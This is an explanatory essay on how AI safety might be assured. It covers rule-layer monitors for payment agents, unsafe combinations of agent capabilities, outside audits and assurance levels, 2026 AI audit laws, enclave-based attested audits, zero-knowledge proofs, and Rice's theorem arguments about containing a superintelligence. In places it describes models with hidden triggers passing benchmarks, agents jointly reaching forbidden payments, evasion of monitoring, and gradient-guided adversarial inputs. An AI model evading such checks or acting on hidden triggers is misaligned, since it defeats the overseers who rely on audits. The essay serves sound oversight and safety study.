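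The paper reports no experiments of its own. Its figure of 5 microseconds per decision comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules with a formal model in Lean. Proof also adds little to a single simple decision, since ordinary code can check that 8,400 is less than 10,000. Proof is more useful for establishing general facts about a policy. For example, Amazon proved that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the software reads them in.

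Rashie names the translation from English as the main weak point. One of the paper's sample rules bans "trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". For a firm that starts the day with 1 million, this could mean that each trade may be up to 100,000, so ten trades could spend everything. The limit could also shrink with the remaining capital, to 90,000 after a first trade of 100,000, or the day's trades combined could be capped at 100,000. Lean would accept any of the three, because its kernel checks only the formal version. Rashie would first run the gate without blocking anything and compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, which seems sensible. Until someone makes that comparison, the paper's claim that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" has no evidence to support it.

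Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, tested real models. They check whether an AI adviser's recommendation is an order the customer could sensibly place before considering whether it would make money. In one scenario, the customer has $900 and the broker charges $2.50 per $1,000 of each order, rounded up to the next $1,000. Splitting the $900 into two orders of $450 therefore raises the fee from $2.50 to $5. The checker rejects the split without using a share price, and anyone with the saved inputs can reproduce the result.

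Barbieri and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 three times each on 24 deliberately difficult scenarios. With a basic prompt, the two models gave valid advice in 60% and 53% of runs. Stating the rules in the prompt made little difference (58% and 57%). When ordinary code calculated the fees first and gave the models the results, validity rose to 100% and 99%. The researchers conclude that the models had failed at computation, not judgement. That fits GPT-5.5 well, but most of Opus 4.8's failures were answers that gave no amounts, which are harder to classify.

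A gate that could only allow or refuse would have stopped the same bad advice, but would have left the customer with none they could use in at least 40% of the basic runs. Most of the benefit came from moving the arithmetic into fixed code. That code also needed testing, because for some amounts between $625 and $1,000, an earlier version of the researchers' planner split the money and paid the extra $2.50 every time.

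The third preprint offers the least evidence. Abak (2026), in *Phionyx*, describes software that treats a language model's output as a noisy sensor reading and passes it through 46 fixed steps before anything reaches the user. Abak ran the same input 100 times on one machine with a fixed seed, and the software's control signals were identical every time. This confirms that the fixed code is deterministic, but by Abak's own equations the control signals depend partly on the model's output, so a different answer from the model can still lead to a different decision. Phionyx also detected every rule violation in its own automated tests, but Abak, who founded the organisation that develops it, states that nobody has tested this detection under attack or audited the system independently.

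### Harm that the rules cannot express

Irvine notes that the reference monitor concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) says that a system is secure only relative to some specification, just as an action is legal only relative to some body of law. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, as *Agenra* acknowledges.

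The payment agent's rule layer can enforce "never pay the same invoice twice" because it has a list of paid invoices, but it cannot enforce "pay only for work that somebody did". If an approved supplier bills 4,000 for repairs it never made, the supplier, account, amount and invoice number all pass. The firm could require a completion form signed by the site manager, but the layer could only check the signature, not whether the manager had looked at the repairs.

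Defenders of rule layers reply that a policy can grow. In the design by Barbieri and colleagues, each new requirement is one more yes-or-no test, and adding it changes none of the others. Builders can also bring in different kinds of facts. Most existing monitors look at where a value came from and which tool may receive it, whereas *ConfGuard* checks the value against a physical model of the machine. According to the paper, the two kinds of monitor reject entirely different calls, so an operator can use both. (It follows that either one alone would miss everything the other catches.)

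Giving a vague harm a number doesn't define it. *ArkEcho* describes a gate that blocks a chatbot's reply because its "Moral Harm Index" is 0.92, below the threshold of 0.95, so a lower score apparently means more harm. The comparison is deterministic, but the decision depends on how the software calculated the 0.92. The gate's developer reports 91% fewer unsafe replies in internal pilots, and adds that nobody was trying to defeat the gate.

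Other rules are hard to write because they depend on what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor which can only allow or refuse will either block legitimate work or let harmful actions through. It proposes delaying the effects by having the agent edit a private copy of the files, which the monitor examines before making the changes real. A payment can't be tested on a copy this way, because the money is gone once the bank sends it. The rule layer can at most hold the order until it has more information or a person decides.

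*Tether* (2026) uses a similar delay for agents that run terminal commands. These commands are not typed actions, and their text may not show which files they will change. *Tether* runs each command in a disposable layer of the file system, works out what it did, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits every action so far. The policy engine has a Lean proof that covers action sequences of any length, but the result still depends on a separate component correctly identifying what each command did.

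A firm can also block any action that no rule expressly permits. An unforeseen type of action then results in a late payment and perhaps an annoyed supplier, which is usually better than losing the money. But this doesn't help with the false repair bill, because the rules expressly permit that payment.

### Parts that are safe alone and unsafe together

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the defences shipped with agents mostly examine one tool call at a time, and proposes checking the whole sequence against a rule in temporal logic. The firm might let its agent read salary records and send email, but forbid any outside email once the agent has read the records. A checker can enforce that rule only if it has a record of the agent's earlier calls.

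With several agents, the problem extends to what they can do together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a theorem that two agents can each have a safe set of capabilities while the union of the two sets is unsafe. A set is safe in this sense if it contains no forbidden capabilities and none can be reached by combining the ones it contains.

The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let *u*₁ be the power to add an account to the approved list, *u*₂ the power to pay any account on the list, and *f* the power to pay a new account that no person has checked. The firm forbids *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ can't pay anybody, and one with only *u*₂ can't pay a new account. Together, the two agents have *f*. Firms have long divided such duties between two employees, who would have to collude to misuse them. Two agents that automatically act on each other's output could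 do the same damage without colluding.

The problem arises because *f* requires both powers at once. If every capability depended on just one other, anything the pair could reach, one of them could reach alone. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks that used several tools. Harmless cases would count too, such as a travel itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking, so the figure doesn't measure how often joint requirements cause harm.

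Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied its consequences for decades. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Spera, who works at a company, has filed a provisional patent on the method. The paper also claims that checking components one by one can never guarantee the safety of the whole, however carefully they are designed, which goes further than the theorem. If the firm lets no agent have *u*₁ and leaves the approved list to its staff, no group of agents can reach *f*, and the firm can confirm this by checking each agent separately. But someone must already know about the dangerous combination to choose that restriction.

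Spera proposes checking the agents' capabilities jointly. Computing everything a given group can reach takes time roughly proportional to the size of the list of capabilities and rules. Finding all the smallest dangerous combinations in advance is much harder in general, though a firm would need to do it only once for each version of the list. A single gate with one shared record can check the firm's own agents, provided it handles simultaneous requests correctly (*Agenra*'s proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time). If one of the agents belongs to a supplier, there may be no single gate that handles both agents' requests, and the companies may not want to show each other what their agents can do.

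## The case for inspection by outsiders

Two companies that refuse to show each other their agents may still agree to show both to an auditor. Financial audits have long worked this way. Accountants read a company's confidential records, and the public sees only their conclusions. Many researchers and lawmakers want a similar arrangement for the most capable AI models. A rule layer can limit what a model does through a fixed set of tools, but people also use these models in ways that nobody listed in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to write a full specification for a system as general as a chatbot. A proof of safety needs such a specification, so supporters of inspection want to rely instead on evidence gathered by people who gain nothing from a favourable result.

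Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders check AI developers' safety claims using information the public cannot see. By "frontier" they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret. They also think developers should not check themselves, because a company judging whether its own model is safe also wants to release it before competitors release theirs. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded an institute called AVERI to promote such audits, as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the industry's auditor.

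Some people support both inspection and proof. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the auditing proposal and the 2024 case for guaranteed safe AI, and Max Tegmark co-wrote an earlier paper on what auditors need to see.

### What older industries suggest

Many industries accepted outside scrutiny only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues give the example of medicines, which required approval before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. By contrast, aviation industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. AVERI hopes AI companies will likewise see audits as something that helps them sell to hospitals, insurers and governments.

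The same industries show how scrutiny can fail. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could face the same problem, because there are only a few frontier developers. Financial auditing also suffers from an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise less than that.

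Accountants can also compare a company's stated cash balance with the bank's records. An AI auditor who wants to confirm that a model can't help with a cyberattack has no such record to consult, and can only report having tried to get help and failed.

### What an audit examines

An audit of a frontier developer covers much more than the model. The auditor reads documents such as risk assessments, incident reports and notes from the meetings where managers approved a release, then interviews staff to learn whether they follow the written process. Next, the auditor tests the model's behaviour, ideally both with and without its safety filters, because testing without them shows how much harm the model could do if they failed. The auditor may also study the weights directly, though people disagree about how much anyone can learn from them. The audit also covers security, because a thief who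 copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

Testing a model's behaviour can itself be dangerous. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked the websites of businesses and governments that year while people were testing the agents' hacking ability. An auditor who removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do therefore needs a secure test environment as much as the developer does.

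Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a true finding about one part of it can mislead. The public model may behave well while staff use a riskier one internally. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as with the two payment agents that can jointly pay an unchecked account. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the stored weights poorly guarded.

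Who selects the evidence also matters. Suppose a developer has granted 10,000 exceptions to its safety rules, 1% of them improper. An auditor who reads 200 randomly chosen records has about an 87% chance of finding at least one improper exception. If the developer chooses the 200, the chance may be zero.

Findings also go out of date, so AVERI proposes matching the timing of checks to the speed of change. Its proposal includes a deep review of a company's governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that can change overnight, such as filter settings.

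### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can find depends on what the developer opens up. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already argued that this was too little. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs.
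- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box:** the auditor has everything inside the model, including the weights, and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

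Black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If an attacker can add any 20 tokens to the end of an invoice, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible additions. With the weights, an auditor can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. The auditor can then start with the tokens that the gradient suggests are most likely to push the model towards paying. The search may still miss the worst addition, but if a determined search with the weights finds nothing, that is better evidence than the same result from guesswork.

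An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Suppose a model always refuses to give advice on weapons, but gives competent advice after brief fine-tuning on harmless material. It probably already had the knowledge, and a thief with the weights could extract it the same way. An auditor limited to queries would have seen only the refusals, and might not have known whether they came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

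Not everyone thinks an audit has to go this deep. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the necessary minimum. They point out that it reduces some of the risks of stronger access, works for any type of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It shows this only if the auditor queries the same system that customers use. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

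Google went further than Cen and Alur when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditor had, and that people who want more scrutiny should ask for more access. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the weights but not copy them.

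### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues turn this advice into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What may still escape notice | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
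|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available in January 2026 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
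| 3 (high) | Several years | All models and weights, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Also hardware samples, with unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as rough and very uncertain, and they assumed that large investments would begin soon when they gave dates for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 was already the highest level anyone had reached. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review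 among the first examples.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being examined is the one customers use. A level 3 auditor can look anywhere, and a level 4 auditor assumes that the company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the level 4 standard from arms control and intend it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

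The scale lets insurers and regulators ask for something more specific than "an audit". Nobody yet knows how often an audit at each level would miss a serious problem. Measuring that would require many more audits, preferably including some in which the company hides a fault to see whether the auditor finds it.

### Safety cases

An auditor needs something to check all this evidence against, and one candidate is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for applying them to AI because developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do so.

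A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the payment agent, the large claim might be that fraud will cost the firm less than 50,000 a year. The smaller claims would be that every order passes through the rule layer, that nobody can edit the limits without permission, that staff check each new account before approving it, that reviewers catch most false invoices, and that the bank will stop payments quickly if asked. A mathematical proof could support the first of these. The others need access records, interviews, tests with fake invoices and a phone call to the bank. A safety case can combine proofs with weaker kinds of evidence, and it shows the reader which kind supports each claim.

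Writing the claims down also shows how doubts add up. Suppose the firm is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the large claim needs all of them. The firm can then be only about 77% sure of the large claim if the possible errors are independent (0.95^5), and at least 75% sure however they are related. It must also be sure that the five claims are enough to establish the large one. An AI developer might need hundreds of claims, some about things that nobody has measured.

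A weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. Under AVERI's proposal, auditors at level 2 would see the unredacted safety case and verify most or all of it. They would also need to look for what it leaves out, as a reviewer of a mathematical specification does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that researchers could eventually develop a safety case for a whole company, covering the models it uses internally and how it makes decisions.

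### What binds whom in December 2026

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit an outside safety auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require it, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which OpenAI endorsed. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits begin a year later. The audits apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Act also covers developers based elsewhere if people in Illinois can use their models.

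The auditor will check whether the company complies with its own published safety framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a wider shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. But the company writes the framework, and an unambitious one is easier to comply with. The Act lists topics that the framework must address, such as the security of unreleased weights and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but leaves much of the content to the company.

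The company also decides which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency receive the redacted version (DLA Piper, 2026). The company must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The software distributor Carahsoft gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By AVERI's estimate, a level 2 audit could cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

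California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register with the state if they assess whether AI systems comply with its laws, and SB 813, which lets the state recognise "independent verification organisations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the rules on independence. For example, auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the same matter at the company in the past 12 months. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but an executive order nine days after the signing brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Companies have a reason to volunteer for audits, because an audit can help limit their legal liability.

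In November a panel convened by Newsom recommended compulsory testing by licensed auditors against baseline standards set by the state. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that regulators would receive the auditors' findings without redactions, unlike in Illinois. The state legislature would have to pass these proposals. Several bills in Congress would require audits nationally, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own audit if the federal rules are at least as strict.

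The European Union relies more on its own officials. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Fortune, the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also says that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access. The Act will also require AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, to log events automatically, though this requirement doesn't apply yet. The logs will help an auditor reconstruct what a system did, but they won't show what is in its weights.

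The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of the company's board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they should test. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

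Some companies have promised more than that. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators can see decisions as managers make them, which is closer to AVERI's level 3 than a three-week test is. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and embedded evaluators may find it harder to stay independent of the people they see every day.

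### Owners who can refuse

The more completely an owner controls an AI system, the harder it is for anyone else to insist on an audit. An owner who has the data, the weights and the hardware, and also makes the rules, can refuse an inspection or choose a friendly inspector. Sovereignty and auditability are partly in conflict, although vendors often advertise both. A state can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but it has little power over another government that runs its own model in its own data centre. Even within the EU, the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

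Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company denies access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as the standards for financial auditors allow. This puts pressure on a company that needs a clean report to win customers. A government that doesn't need to reassure anyone would lose little by refusing, unless a rival had agreed to hold back only if it could inspect.

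Companies seldom refuse inspection outright; more often they choose and pay the inspector. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark and a possible remedy from the governor's panel, in which state officials would assign evaluations to auditors. AVERI's proposal would require funding from outside the company for level 3 audits. But if a government owns the model, having the state pick the auditor would still let the owner choose its own inspector.

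Control over a system can also help an auditor. A firm that runs a model on its own machines can give its auditor the weights. If it rents a foreign model over the internet, as He and Yu's "sovereign" design permits, it can offer only its own logs and the ability to send queries. The model's maker decides whether the auditor gets anything more, so the firm may be unable to get the model inspected even if it has complete control of its rule layer.

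Some owners have good reasons for secrecy. Leaked weights would be valuable to competitors and criminals, privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may stop foreign inspectors from seeing certain information. Companies considering a merger handle similar worries with "clean teams", whose members see confidential records but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, using its computers. The developer would still have to trust the auditors with its secrets, and the public would have to trust the auditors' account of what they saw.

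### Attested audits

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. It uses an enclave, which works like a small encrypted computer inside an ordinary one. The people who run the outer computer can't read or change what happens in the enclave, provided the hardware works as its maker claims.

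The method depends on hashes (file fingerprints) and on a secret signing key that nobody can extract from the chip. An audit goes through these steps:

1. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties the key to a hash of the software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. They now know that only this software can read what they encrypt with the key. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
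3. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model and the tests, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

Customers can benefit too. A customer sends a prompt to an enclave that loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The enclave returns the reply with a signed record. If the reply is harmful, the customer can show a regulator that it came from a model that passed the audit. A firm that accidentally deployed the wrong version would also find out, because the hashes wouldn't match.

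Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into memory, they stored its weights at lower precision (quantisation). The quantised model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the higher-precision version on a graphics chip, and also did worse at summarising text. It gave toxic replies to 2.4% of provocative prompts, close to the other version's 2.6%.

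The prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. They would cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48, based on the paper's prices. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, though they note that the largest models won't fit on one chip.

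The parties still have to trust several things, most importantly the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, whose key signs the attestations. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but they acknowledge that one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights. A government that wants sovereign AI may also end up relying on a foreign chip company instead of a foreign inspector.

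Users must also trust that the tests measure something worthwhile. An attestation can prove that a model scored 97% on a benchmark, but a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour could get the same score. If the enclave can hold only a reduced version of the model, the audit applies directly only to that version. The hardware can certify that the developer made the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The gap of 7.5 percentage points in the general-knowledge scores is a reason for caution, although differences in the set-up may explain part of it.

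### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a particular secret model produces a particular output from a particular input.

As a simplified example, suppose a bank scores each supplier with the formula *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are facts about the supplier and *a* and *b* are secret weights. The bank first publishes *A* = *g*^*a* and *B* = *g*^*b*, where *g* is a public number. It uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work out *a* from *A* when the numbers are large. Later it claims that a supplier with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 scores 41, which is correct if *a* = 2 and *b* = 7. Anyone can check the claim without knowing the weights by testing whether *A*^3 × *B*^5 equals *g*^41,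 because the left side is *g*^(3*a* + 5*b*). If the two match, the score is the one given by the weights the bank committed to at the start. Real schemes also mix in random numbers so that nobody can discover small weights by trying them all, and they can keep individual scores secret too.

A large neural network performs billions of multiplications for each token, along with other operations that are harder to express in this form, and the proof has to cover them all. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system for checking the outputs of machine-learning models as orders of magnitude slower. That currently rules out routine use on the largest models. If outsiders are allowed to hold the weights, they can run the model again instead of relying on a proof, as long as it gives exactly the same output the second time.

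A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with trust in the mathematics of the encryption and the software that implements it. Otherwise it has the same limits as an attestation. Proving a score doesn't fix a flawed test, and both methods tie a result to one model but can't show that the owner has no others. To rule out a hidden model, inspectors would have to account for the owner's chips and what each had been computing. AVERI's proposal includes such checks at its highest level, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026.

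## The case that no such guarantee is possible

Some critics of provably safe AI say that no amount of money or computing power could deliver it. They make two arguments, which need separate answers. Some rely on theorems, proved between the 1930s and the 1950s, about questions that no computer program can answer. Others accept that people can prove facts about software but doubt that a proof can cover the physical world, where most of the harm would happen.

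### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose such a program, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and runs *H* to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *D* loops forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* halts. *H* therefore gives the wrong result when *D* is given its own text, so *H* cannot exist.

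*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this result from halting to almost everything a program might do. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. The theorem applies to behaviour, such as whether a program will ever pay a thief, but not to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "pay", which anyone can check.

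The proof for harmful behaviour is short. Suppose a checker *C* could always tell whether a program will ever send the firm's money to a thief. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program *Q* that does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I* in a sealed simulation with no connection to the bank.
2. If that run ends, it sends the money to the thief.

*Q* sends the money if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never does. We could therefore find out whether *T* halts on *I* by giving *C* the text of *Q*, without running *Q*. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, *C* would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so *C* cannot exist. The same argument works if we replace the payment with some other behaviour. A faster computer wouldn't help, and neither would a more intelligent checker, because an AI checker is also a program.

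### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this proof to an AI far more capable than any person. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine whose program *R* takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output, *R*(*D*). *R* must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which means it can run any program. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that *R*(*D*) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

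Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides whether *R*(*D*) will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues show that no such procedure exists. Their proof uses a program like *Q* that runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any such program and that its language contains at least one harmful instruction. They conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

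Their definition covers much more than superintelligence. Ignoring memory limits, an old laptop can also run any program, so a laptop connected to the bank would be uncontainable too. The proof requires that the machine be able to carry out the harmful instruction as soon as an arbitrary calculation ends. A laptop that can pay only through the two-signature gate will never send a large unsigned payment, whatever it calculates, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The definition also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. A guard that blocked everything it couldn't prove harmless might keep people safe, but it wouldn't count as containment.

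Formal verification often restricts which programs a machine can run. Alfonseca and colleagues considered this approach for a superintelligence and rejected it. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program, would have powerful sensors, and would take in the state of the world, because people would want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. The language is not much of an obstacle, since programmers can write the payment gate in a general-purpose language and still prove facts about it. The breadth of the task is a better objection, because a machine that can affect the world in more ways needs more gates. Its owners may not know what each gate should stop, though the theorem doesn't show that they could never find out.

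One of the paper's examples shows how much people can still settle without a general method. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, a "busy beaver" is one that writes the most symbols. No method identifies busy beavers of every size. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 unresolved programs with only five internal states would run forever, but they couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

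Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that covers every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Verification tools usually avoid the problem by returning "not proved" when they can't settle a case, and a gate can then reject the program. But a tool that always finishes and never passes a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of them to the tool would produce the checker that the theorem rules out.

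For example, suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, for which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, and pays a thief if it finds any. In 1980 nobody knew whether this program was harmless. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in the 1990s, showed that it is. But a firm in 1980 could have declined to run the program, or put it behind a gate that allows payments only to approved accounts. Either choice would have guaranteed that the thief received nothing, even though the theorem was still unproved.

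Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. They add that developers can still build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. For instance, if every operation on a bank account leaves the balance at or above zero, so does any sequence of those operations.

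Real computers also have finite memories, whereas the theorems assume that memory can grow without limit. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states. If it receives no new input, it must halt or start repeating itself within 2^*n* steps, so in principle we could find out everything it will ever do by watching it. In practice this is hopeless, because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states. A proof doesn't have to check the states one at a time, though. The proof about the water tank covered infinitely many water levels in a couple of lines because the tank follows a simple rule. Neural networks have far less structure that a proof can use, and the computation needed to prove anything about them rises quickly with their size.

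*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a three-way trade-off. A verification method can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it is sound (it never passes an unsafe system), it is complete over the full range of inputs, and it is fast enough to use. A verification gate that sometimes returns "not proved" is not complete.

If an AI rewrites its own code, a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can guarantee in general that a certified property will survive self-modification. The owner could require a new proof for each version before it runs, as Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would. If nobody could find a proof for a useful improvement, the owner would have to do without it, and a less careful competitor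 might adopt it anyway.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

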